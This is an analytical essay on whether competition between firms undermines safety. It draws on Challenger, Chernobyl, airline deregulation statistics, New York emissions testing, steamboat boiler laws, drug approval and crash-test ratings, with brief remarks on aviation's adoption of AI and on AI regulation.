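NASA was the only organisation launching Americans into space when the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. The fault was in one of the two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, pressure bent the joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring outwards at once to fill the gap. Rubber springs back slowly when cold, and on that unusually cold morning hot gas escaped through a joint and burned towards the main fuel tank.

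Engineers first found an eroded O-ring in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then repeatedly waived the restriction.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged them to prove the danger. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the first recommendation or the recent history of O-ring damage. It thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

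The engineers compared only the flights that had damaged O-rings, although they had data on the others. Because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, temperature seemed not to matter. Selecting flights by their outcome hid a real cause here. O-rings were damaged on all four flights with joints colder than 66°F, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

NASA faced schedule pressure. One early plan called for a flight every week, and in 1985 the agency still projected 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system, because NASA had not provided the resources its schedule required.

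Some of this pressure involved competition. Congress and the White House wanted the shuttle to fly reliably at internationally competitive prices, and Europe's Ariane rocket was taking commercial satellites that NASA hoped to launch. But NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights to win approval for the shuttle in 1972, seven years before Ariane first flew. On its last mission, Challenger carried a schoolteacher and a communications satellite for NASA's own use, so delaying the launch by a day would not have lost a customer to Ariane.

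Thiokol was the only supplier of the boosters, but it was negotiating a new contract and NASA was considering a second supplier. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to satisfy a major customer. A possible competitor may have made them more anxious to please NASA, though a company with one very large customer has that motive anyway.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan doubted that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she describes how engineers and managers examined each case of O-ring damage, found a technical reason to accept it and recorded it as an acceptable risk, which made the next case seem normal. Barkett and colleagues contrast this account with the "amoral calculator" of other theories, who breaks a safety rule after judging that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. In Vaughan's account,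 NASA's staff mostly followed their rules and believed the launch was safe.

Her account of gradually changing standards explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals better than it explains why, on the evening before the launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers within hours of hearing a clear recommendation. But a company calculating its commercial interest might well have refused to approve the launch, since losing a shuttle endangered its business more than a delay did. Thiokol later gave up $10 million in fees but remained the only supplier.

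The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The agency was under political pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and it gave managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. NASA had no competing station to beat, but its managers had a countdown similar to the one Boeing's managers had for the 737 MAX.

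### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, owned and regulated the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and no company could compete with it for customers.

The RBMK reactor design had two dangerous features. If the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which could produce more steam. The control rods, which operators lowered to stop the reaction, had graphite sections beneath them. When a rod entered from its highest position, the graphite pushed out water and briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core.

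On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had let the reactor's power fall too low and withdrawn almost all the control rods to raise it again. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods added to a power surge, and the reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 people died within months, mostly from radiation, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands.

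Soviet specialists already knew about both weaknesses. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial meltdown in 1975, and tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the effect of the graphite in 1983. The designers told other plants about the Ignalina result but cut corners by not correcting the rods in time, and operators never received a full account of the Leningrad accident. After the explosion, engineers altered the rods and fuel in the remaining reactors.

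Secrecy also distorted the first explanations. In 1986 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying on what Soviet officials told them, mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 they revised their report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

The Soviet plan put pressure on the Chernobyl plant much as a market might have. Managers reportedly declared the reactor complete at the end of 1983, in time for an annual deadline, although the turbine test had not yet succeeded. On 25 April 1986 an official in Kyiv postponed the test by about nine hours because the grid needed electricity, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. Managers could earn bonuses and promotion by meeting production targets, but could not expect either for stopping the reactor over a fault that the state would not acknowledge.

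Nobody outside the system could penalize anyone for taking the risk. The Soviet Union had no independent courts, free press or strong nuclear regulator, and customers had no other supplier. Economic theory predicts carelessness under those conditions with or without a competitor.

### The Comet

De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, failed because of metal fatigue, which its makers did not understand. In metal fatigue, repeated stress weakens a part that could easily withstand the same stress once. The Comet entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. British investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked near the corner of an opening.

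De Havilland had tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue by putting it through about 18,000 pressure cycles, far more than either lost aircraft had flown. But it had already overloaded the same section in a strength test, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue. The fatigue test therefore overstated how long the cabins of ordinary Comets would last. The design does not count as corner-cutting, because De Havilland did not skip a measure it knew to be necessary.

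The decision to resume flights is harder to defend. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets after the first of these crashes, made about 60 modifications and began flying them again ten weeks later without knowing the cause. The second crash came just over two weeks later. National pride and the wish to protect Britain's lead may have encouraged the haste, though the officials who approved the flights had no evidence pointing to fatigue. Boeing and Douglas then benefited from the investigators' findings and de Havilland's delay.

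### Neither necessary nor sufficient

| | A serious safety failure | No comparable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Close commercial rival | DC-10, 737 MAX, Takata's airbags | TriStar, Airbus A320neo, Autoliv's airbags |
| No close commercial rival | Challenger, Columbia, Chernobyl | Hardly anyone has written about these |

The bottom row shows that an organisation with no commercial rival can still neglect a known danger. The right-hand column shows that firms can face a determined rival without making the same mistake. These cases are evidence against the claims that competition always ruins safety and that removing it would be enough to restore safety.

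But competition could still make failures more frequent. Suppose it doubles each new product's chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. Then 98% of products with rivals would never have a disaster, and some products without rivals would. Among twenty products of each kind, there would most likely be no disasters, so we could not detect the difference from a handful of famous cases. We cannot calculate the two rates from the table either, because one of its cells is almost empty.

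Before the DC-10, Challenger and Chernobyl accidents, the organisation responsible had already seen the dangerous fault in a test or an earlier incident, and it chose a partial repair or kept operating. In each case, no one independent of the organisation insisted on a full repair. When they made that choice, McDonnell Douglas was worried about a competitor, NASA about its launch schedule and the Soviet designers about their reputation. A rival is probably most dangerous when a firm knows about a fault and has to decide whether to admit it to its customers.

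## How often does competition lower safety across a whole industry?

Airline deregulation in the United States was close to an experiment on competition and safety. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal control over fares and routes, but the FAA went on regulating safety. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, before mergers reduced it. Researchers could count accidents at all the airlines, including the many that never had a serious one.

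Regulation had kept airlines from undercutting one another's fares, so they competed on service. Many people feared that after deregulation, airlines would pay for cheaper tickets by skimping on maintenance and training. In *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* (1987), the economists McKenzie and Shughart wrote that they had expected deregulation to increase deaths. Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) reviewed the studies of whether it had.

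### Accidents before and after 1978

Flying became safer after deregulation on every main measure.

| Measure | Before | After | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per billion passenger-miles | 1.19 (1972–78) | 0.48 (1979–86) | −60% | McKenzie and Shughart |
| Passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) | −66% | Barnett and Higgins, cited by Rose |
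| Accidents per departure, large airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–87 | −36% | Moses and Savage |

Accident rates had been falling for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved, so these figures do not show that competition made flying safer. Competition could have slowed the improvement without stopping it. To check, Rose fitted a trend to the accident rates for 1955 to 1977 and extended it past deregulation. The later rates followed the trend closely. Those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from chance.

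McKenzie and Shughart adjusted for the long-term trend, the amount of flying and the numbers of controllers and safety inspectors, and found no detectable effect on deaths. But their test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because one crash of a large aircraft can dominate a year's total. Yearly deaths ranged from 7 to 460 between 1972 and 1986.

The causes of accidents are more informative. If airlines had made dangerous cuts to maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose describes, classified each accident by the event that started it. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' total accident rate fell by 54%, while their rate of accidents started by equipment failure fell by 71%.

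Reports of near misses between aircraft are a poor guide to danger, although they increased from 231 in 1972 to 840 in 1986. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA did not punish airlines for near misses they reported, and it received an average of 1,620 reports a year. The 1972 figure is so low because this immunity had just ended.

### Longer gaps between engine overhauls

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied the service histories of Pratt & Whitney jet engines. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly longer between major overhauls, but the engines were no more likely to shut down in flight. Kennet suggests that competition led airlines to schedule overhauls more efficiently. An earlier version covered only 42 engines at seven airlines, too few to rule out a small increase in failures. Still, a cut in maintenance is not necessarily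 corner-cutting, since some of the work that airlines dropped may have done little for safety.

Other precautions weakened. Airlines hired so many pilots that average experience fell, especially at commuter airlines and smaller jet airlines. The FAA had to certify the new airlines with a shrinking staff, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. An FAA official later admitted that the agency had left most routine inspections undone. Official investigators partly blamed poor FAA oversight for the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington and for several commuter accidents in 1985.

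Moses and Savage therefore distinguish two ways deregulation could reduce safety. It could weaken airlines' reasons to be careful, or it could create more work than the government's inspectors, controllers and airports could handle. They found little sign that airlines had become less careful, except in commuter flying. They were more worried about the extra work, although its effects had not yet shown up in the accident figures. Their data end in 1987, three years after the FAA began rebuilding its inspection force.

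### Commuter airlines and newcomers

Flying probably did become less safe for some passengers. Once large airlines could drop unprofitable routes, commuter airlines with small propeller aircraft took over many flights to small towns. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for large jet airlines.

That comparison exaggerates the change. The 20 largest commuter airlines, which usually replaced the jets, had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, while the smallest had 4.08. Commuter flights also made fewer stops, which reduced the risk because most accidents happen during take-off or landing. On 60 routes where commuter aircraft had replaced jets, the average number of intermediate stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Multiplying deaths per million boardings by the average number of flights per trip gives about 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths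 per million trips by jet and 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 by commuter aircraft, an increase of about 45%. Driving between the same towns was more dangerous than either, at around two deaths per million trips.

Commuter flying became safer over the same period, but not because of competition. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on commuter airlines' pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. The airlines' passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half that of 1970–78.

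Another concern was that new jet airlines were inexperienced. Most studies found that they had no more accidents per flight than established airlines, and one found about half as many. But Barnett and Higgins estimated a much higher risk of death, 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new airlines compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The estimate for the new airlines is based on only three accidents that killed passengers, each at a different airline, so one more or one fewer would have changed it by a third.

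Cheaper tickets also attracted people who would otherwise have driven. By one estimate, this saved about 1,700 lives a year on the roads. Rose considers the shift from driving to flying behind that estimate implausibly large, but calculates that even a fifth of it would have saved more than 300 lives a year. That exceeds the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the 1980s. So competition may have made travel safer overall even if it made flying slightly more dangerous.

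### Do airlines with lower profits have more accidents?

National averages can hide differences between airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits.

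In the model, an airline's expected number of accidents is its number of departures multiplied by an accident rate. The rate depends on the airline's margin, experience, average flight length and share of foreign flights, and on whether it operates in Alaska. A separate term for each year accounts for improvements shared by all airlines. The estimated coefficient on the margin is −0.969, so an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 0.969 × 0.076 = 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. In the early 1980s this would have meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

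That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. The same airline had more accidents after a bad year, which could not be explained by some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, where a profit margin 5 percentage points lower was associated with roughly 10 to 14% more accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that they may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. The accident figures are too imprecise to prove that the effect varies with airline size, but a separate analysis of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 supports the pattern. At the smallest airlines, each extra percentage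 point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest, higher margins were associated with more reports, perhaps because airlines have some choice about what to report.

This gives some support to the fear about deregulation. If competition reduces profits, and airlines with lower profits have more accidents, competition should make flying more dangerous. Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, but both findings can be true because the expected effect is small. If competition had cut every airline's margin by 5 percentage points, accidents would have been about 5% more frequent than otherwise, based on the average estimate. The accident rate fell by about half in that period, so a difference that small would not have been noticeable in the national figures.

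Peter Madsen found in 2013 that airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents than those far above or far below them, according to a literature review in Stamolampros's *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (2022). A manager about to miss a target may be more tempted to postpone a repair than one who has already missed it by a wide margin.

### Fuel prices and financial stress

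Stamolampros tested whether financial pressure on all airlines at once affects safety, using the 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at US airlines between June 1990 and December 2014. He compared the monthly totals with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility three months earlier. A 10% rise in fuel prices was followed by 8 to 9% more accidents and incidents, or about one more every two months. Higher interest rates and stock market volatility were also followed by more accidents and incidents.

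Stamolampros then tried to establish whether managers or stressed employees were responsible. Airlines broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices rose, and months with more violations had more accidents. Employees' ratings of their airlines on the website Glassdoor did not predict accidents. Stamolampros concludes that managers' decisions are the more likely explanation. The evidence is indirect, because workplace rules protect baggage handlers and mechanics as well as passengers, and the ratings cover only the last few years of the period. The fuel result is also fragile, because it was statistically significant only with a three-month delay, whereas the results for interest rates and volatility remained significant with other delays.

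Expensive fuel is a cost pressure that even an airline with no competitors would face, although such an airline could more easily raise its fares.

### Does a more concentrated industry have fewer injuries?

Two studies come closer to measuring competition itself. Both use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and an industry of many small firms scores close to zero.

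Stamolampros included the index of industry concentration as an additional factor. Accidents were less frequent when the industry was more concentrated, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually accept.

*Aviation Economics*, a doctoral dissertation (Sleiman, 2021), reports a much stronger effect. Sleiman analysed the number of people injured on board in 850 accidents and incidents between 1995 and 2018. After allowing for the captain's age and experience, the aircraft and the flying conditions, Sleiman found that an increase in industry competition of one standard deviation (about 147 points on the index) multiplied the expected number of injuries by about 5.5. Sleiman argues that airlines facing less competition invest part of their extra profit in safety, and that regulators should count this in favour of mergers.

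The effect is too large to believe. The index varied by 528 points, or 3.6 standard deviations, over the period. If each standard deviation multiplied injuries by 5.5, accidents would have injured more than 400 times as many people when competition was highest as when it was lowest. When the dissertation instead measured competition by the share of passengers flying outside the eight largest airlines, a change of one standard deviation was associated with only 45 to 47% more injuries.

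In the dissertation's data, about 97% of the people on board were unhurt, and most of the deaths occurred in the 19 cases where the aircraft was destroyed, so a few crashes could largely determine the result. The dissertation also considers only flights that had an accident or incident, so it can't show whether competition made accidents more frequent. It contains no direct evidence that airlines spent their extra profits on safety.

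### Why profit and concentration are not rivalry

A firm's profits can fall because of a recession, a strike or bad management, and a firm facing fierce competition can still be profitable if its costs are low. Rose's evidence is therefore about financial pressure from any source, not competition specifically.

Concentration measures the number and size of firms in a market, not how hard they compete. If Airbus and Boeing split the airliner market equally, it would score about 5,000, which is very concentrated. Yet fear of losing American Airlines to Airbus changed Boeing's plans within months. Conversely, eight equal airlines that each served a different part of the country and never flew the same route would have a national index of 1,250. American regulators would call that market unconcentrated, although no passenger would have a choice of airline. The airline industry in Sleiman's study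 had almost exactly that score at its most concentrated.

The race argument is about rivalry. To measure that, a study needs to know which firms a customer could realistically switch to.

### When customers want the test to be lenient

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State meets this requirement. State-licensed private garages test cars and decide whether they pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages and counted the other garages in each one's local market.

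Drivers have good reason to want a lenient emissions test. When a dirty car passes, its owner may avoid expensive repairs and a second test, while other people breathe the exhaust. The station benefits too, because a grateful customer may bring it repair work worth thousands of dollars over the years. Where the state fixes the price of the test, stations cannot compete by charging less, so leniency is one of the few advantages they can offer.

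Mechanics could easily cheat, at least on older cars, by temporarily adjusting a car so that it passed or by testing a cleaner car in its place. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues found that stations with more local competitors passed more cars. They could not watch the mechanics, so they inferred leniency from the pass rates. Several findings make innocent explanations, such as cleaner cars in busier areas, less likely:

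- Competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.
- Stations with more competitors were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car.
- Stations whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.
- New stations, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to become lenient.

Competition affected the results even in markets with only a few stations. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased the effect, but by less than the one before.

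This is the best statistical evidence of a race to the bottom in any of these studies, and Bennett and colleagues use that phrase. They also describe similar behaviour in other fields. Liver-transplant centres that faced competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and the arrival of a third large credit-rating agency led to more generous ratings.

Carmakers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The study used cars' actual emissions instead of laboratory results, and measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose. But high emissions on the road do not always prove fraud, because some carmakers exploited legal gaps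 in the rules.

The contrast with the airlines fits the economic theory. Passengers and airlines both want to avoid crashes caused by carelessness, because passengers die in them, but drivers gain from a careless emissions test. Competition gives customers more of what they want, and in New York they wanted inspectors to break the rules. Enforcement also differed, because a serious air accident is hard to hide and brings federal investigators, while the record of a false pass looks like any other.

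### What aviation workers said about AI

Will Hunt interviewed people who work in aviation for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI before it was safe. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the study found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety and some sign of a "gentle race to the top".

Airlines have thin profit margins and a strong motive to cut costs through automation. Yet companies were using AI mainly to plan routes, support decisions and predict when parts would need maintenance, not to control aircraft. They were reluctant to go further before regulators agreed on how to test such systems, and certification was slow and expensive. The industry also discouraged companies from advertising their safety, since doubts about one airline or aircraft can put people off flying altogether.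 When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

Hunt's study came out in August 2020, while the FAA still had the 737 MAX grounded and a House committee was finishing its inquiry into the two crashes. Gupta's summary mentions the MAX as an example of how severely the industry punishes mistakes. But the MAX is also a counterexample, because it shows that a company in the same industry, with the same regulator and the same threat to its reputation, had already been careless with automation. The software in that case, MCAS, was conventional rather than AI.

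The interviewees may also have described their own industry too favourably. The caution they described may owe more to certification than to competition, because a company gains little by rushing a system that the regulator will not approve. Hunt's study is therefore good evidence that companies were moving slowly in 2020, but weaker evidence that they would have done so without strict rules.

### Can the statistics give a rate?

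None of these studies gives the rate of serious disasters both for firms with strong rivals and for similar firms without them. Researchers would need both rates to say how often competition makes firms unsafe.

Even in aviation, which keeps excellent records, disasters are too rare for researchers to detect a moderate effect of competition. The airlines Rose studied had about 120 fatal accidents in 30 years. Suppose half of their flights had taken place under strong competition and half under weak competition, and the flights were otherwise alike. Chance alone could easily split the accidents 65 to 55. The rate under strong competition would have to be about 40% higher before researchers could be reasonably confident that competition mattered. They would probably miss an effect half that size, though it would have meant about ten extra fatal accidents.

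The airline studies also cover the companies that fly and maintain aircraft, not those that design them. A design fault like the one in MCAS affects every aircraft of its type, and manufacturers launch so few new types that a statistical comparison is hardly possible.

Emissions testing stations provide millions of observations of false passes, but not of injuries. Stations passed 20 to 50% of the cars that should have failed, but researchers can't attribute all of these false passes to competition, because stations with few competitors also had reasons to please their customers.

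The airline record rules out a very large effect under the conditions of the time. If price competition had doubled the accident rate, the rate after 1978 would have been far above the earlier trend. It was not, even though the number of airlines more than doubled and the FAA had fewer inspectors per airline.

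## What has stopped firms competing at the expense of safety?

Airlines still had to meet the FAA's safety rules after deregulation. American steamboats in the 1830s competed just as hard with almost no federal safety rules, and their boilers repeatedly exploded.

### How steamboats got better inspectors

Congress first considered a steamboat safety bill in 1824, after an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. It did not pass one until July 1838, ten weeks after the boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) says the *Moselle* was built for speed and held the record for the trip between Cincinnati and St. Louis. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing.

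The 1838 law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but didn't define a safe boiler. Judges appointed the inspectors, and owners paid them five dollars a certificate. A boat that called at many ports could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors who wanted the fee had a reason to be lenient. Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008) calls this a "regulatory race to the bottom", and it closely resembles the competition among New York's emissions garages. The law also made negligent crews liable to prosecution for manslaughter. But in the law's first ten years, the government brought only 18 prosecutions and won nine, and six of those convicted escaped some or all of their punishment.

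In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing another boat, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later, though it had been considering one since 1848. The new law made four important changes:

- Inspectors received a fixed salary, and those in one district could not cancel repairs ordered in another.
- They tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.
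- One safety valve had to be in a locked case, so that the crew could not hold it shut to gain speed.
- Pilots and engineers needed a licence, which inspectors could take away.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates yearly death rates from explosions on the western rivers. The table averages these estimates for the years under each law. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

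| Law in force | Years | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1825–37 | 27 |
| 1838 law | 1839–51 | 9 |
| 1852 law | 1853–60 | 3 |

The risk of an explosion was already falling as boilermakers and engineers improved their equipment. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law reduced explosions but the 1838 law had no measurable effect. From 1853 to 1860 there were about 60% fewer explosions per person-mile than the earlier trend predicted, although the difference shrank from 77% in the first year to 42% in the last.

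Official totals show a steeper fall, from 1,571 deaths in the five years before the 1852 law to 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. The first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the first number to adjust for this still leaves a fall of about 60%.

Whether the law worked by restraining competition is less clear. Langlois and colleagues call racing a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of explosions, most of which happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat, so the water level fell and the exposed metal weakened. Pumps that kept working at the dock became common shortly before 1852. Competition may have made crews more impatient, but owners would have wanted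 short stops even without rivals.

The 1852 law left gaps. It kept the old fee system for boats that carried no passengers, and local officials still carried out the inspections. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps, and more than 1,700 died. A boilermaker had wanted to make extensive repairs, but the crew persuaded him to patch the boiler instead. Lindsey blames corruption and lax oversight, which Congress tried to correct in 1871 by creating a central inspection service.

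Lindsey compares the 1838 law with S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, because both left important technical details for later. Lindsey wants AI law to be specific, to put one expert body in charge, and to cover how people use AI as well as how companies build it. The steamboat laws support the argument for expert oversight better than the argument for specific rules. The 1852 law was more detailed, but it also let inspectors waive boiler requirements when they judged it safe to do so, and it let a board of supervising inspectors write further rules. Inspectors probably did better under the 1852 law largely because they no longer depended on owners for their pay.

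Lindsey also describes a safety law that went too far. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the speed limits also applied to the much lighter cars inventors were building by the 1890s. Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the Act, which protected them from a new competitor.

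### Medicines and approval before sale

Drug companies also have reasons to hurry, because an early drug can win much of the market and delays use up its patent. But a company that skips the required safety trials can't sell its drug. If the buyer in the earlier worked example could accept only an approved product, a manufacturer that skipped the tests would have no chance of winning the order, however much the order was worth and however little of the harm the manufacturer had to pay for.

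Askell and colleagues say drug companies rarely compete at the expense of safety because of a combination of regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, though they say unidentified factors may also help. The history of American drug law suggests that regulation mattered most, because patients could already sue or switch brands before Congress required drugs to be approved.

The first federal drug law, in 1906, prohibited false labels but did not require proof that a medicine was safe. In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was safe. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies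 to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Thalidomide provides some of the best evidence that requiring approval before a drug could be sold worked. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Its American distributor wanted to start selling it in 1961, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. The drug was still awaiting approval when doctors abroad discovered the birth defects.

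Approval worked less well for Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The FDA approved it in May 1999, about five months after its main competitor, Celebrex. A large trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx as in those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA could not then order a label change, and it did not reach agreement with Merck on one until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

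Merck completed the trials that the FDA required before it sold Vioxx, so it did not rush an untested drug to market. But once Vioxx was on sale, a stronger warning would have helped Celebrex, a competing drug, which gave Merck a reason to interpret the evidence favourably.

### Making car safety visible

More than 50,000 people died on American roads in 1966. *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book by the campaigner Ralph Nader, had accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him. The scandal helped to pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. Its first standards required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that safety technology in vehicles had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, though carmakers had introduced some of it before the rules required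 it.

If buyers can't tell which cars are safer, carmakers have no commercial reason to exceed a minimum safety standard. In 1979 NHTSA began publishing the results of tests that crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five more than the standard required. Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, published its first ratings in February 1997. The Rover 100 received one star out of four, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year. That July, Volvo's S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants, which carmakers had complained was impossible because the tests were so severe.

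Crash ratings seem to reflect how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that drivers of cars with its best frontal-crash rating were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its worst.

But carmakers also learn to design for the test, so ratings encourage competition only on the parts of safety that the testers measure. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. It later tried the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again.

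### What an accident costs the firm

Liability requires a firm to compensate the people it hurts, usually years later. Insurance spreads that cost among many firms, so it encourages caution only if careless firms pay higher premiums or cannot get cover. A firm with a bad reputation loses sales, even if no court finds it liable.

Researchers have tested these effects on airlines, since the public hears about nearly every fatal crash. Rose describes a study of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985, which found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Another study found that shares fell by about 2.3% after crashes involving pilot error, and higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the loss.

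Passengers return quickly after a crash. In the first two weeks after a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Eight weeks after the crash, the DC-10's share of bookings was within 10% of normal. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the first months after one of its aircraft crashed in 2000. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, a master's thesis, found no statistically significant avoidance of the MAX on two North American routes. But even a brief reaction can be expensive. Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018, according to INFORMS (2020).

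Competition may strengthen this penalty. One of the studies Rose reviews found that before deregulation, an accident had almost no effect on demand for the airline involved. After deregulation, an airline that had an accident lost the equivalent of 10 to 15% of a month's traffic. Perhaps passengers found it easier to switch once more airlines were competing. But the estimate for the period after deregulation covers only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

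The evidence on aircraft makers is weaker. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft itself. Chalk concluded that market forces explained part of the loss. But Rose points out that the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago may have had a large effect on the average. Chalk's data showed no significant loss for Boeing or Lockheed.

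Even after the Chicago crash, investors may have been reacting to the regulator as well as to McDonnell Douglas's reputation. The company's shares fell by about 10% in the first four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded the DC-10. On news of the grounding, American Airlines' shares fell by 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s fell by 2.9%. Shares in airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. After the Iowa crash, the FAA did not ground the DC-10, and McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the rest of the market even though early reports blamed the aircraft's hydraulic design.

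### When the firm cannot pay or the risk is hidden

The threat of lawsuits does little to restrain owners who have little money, as the history of steamboats shows. Most boats belonged to individuals or small partnerships, and Langlois and colleagues think victims seldom sued partly because the owners could not have paid. Insurance did not help either, because by 1842 insurers had stopped covering boiler explosions.

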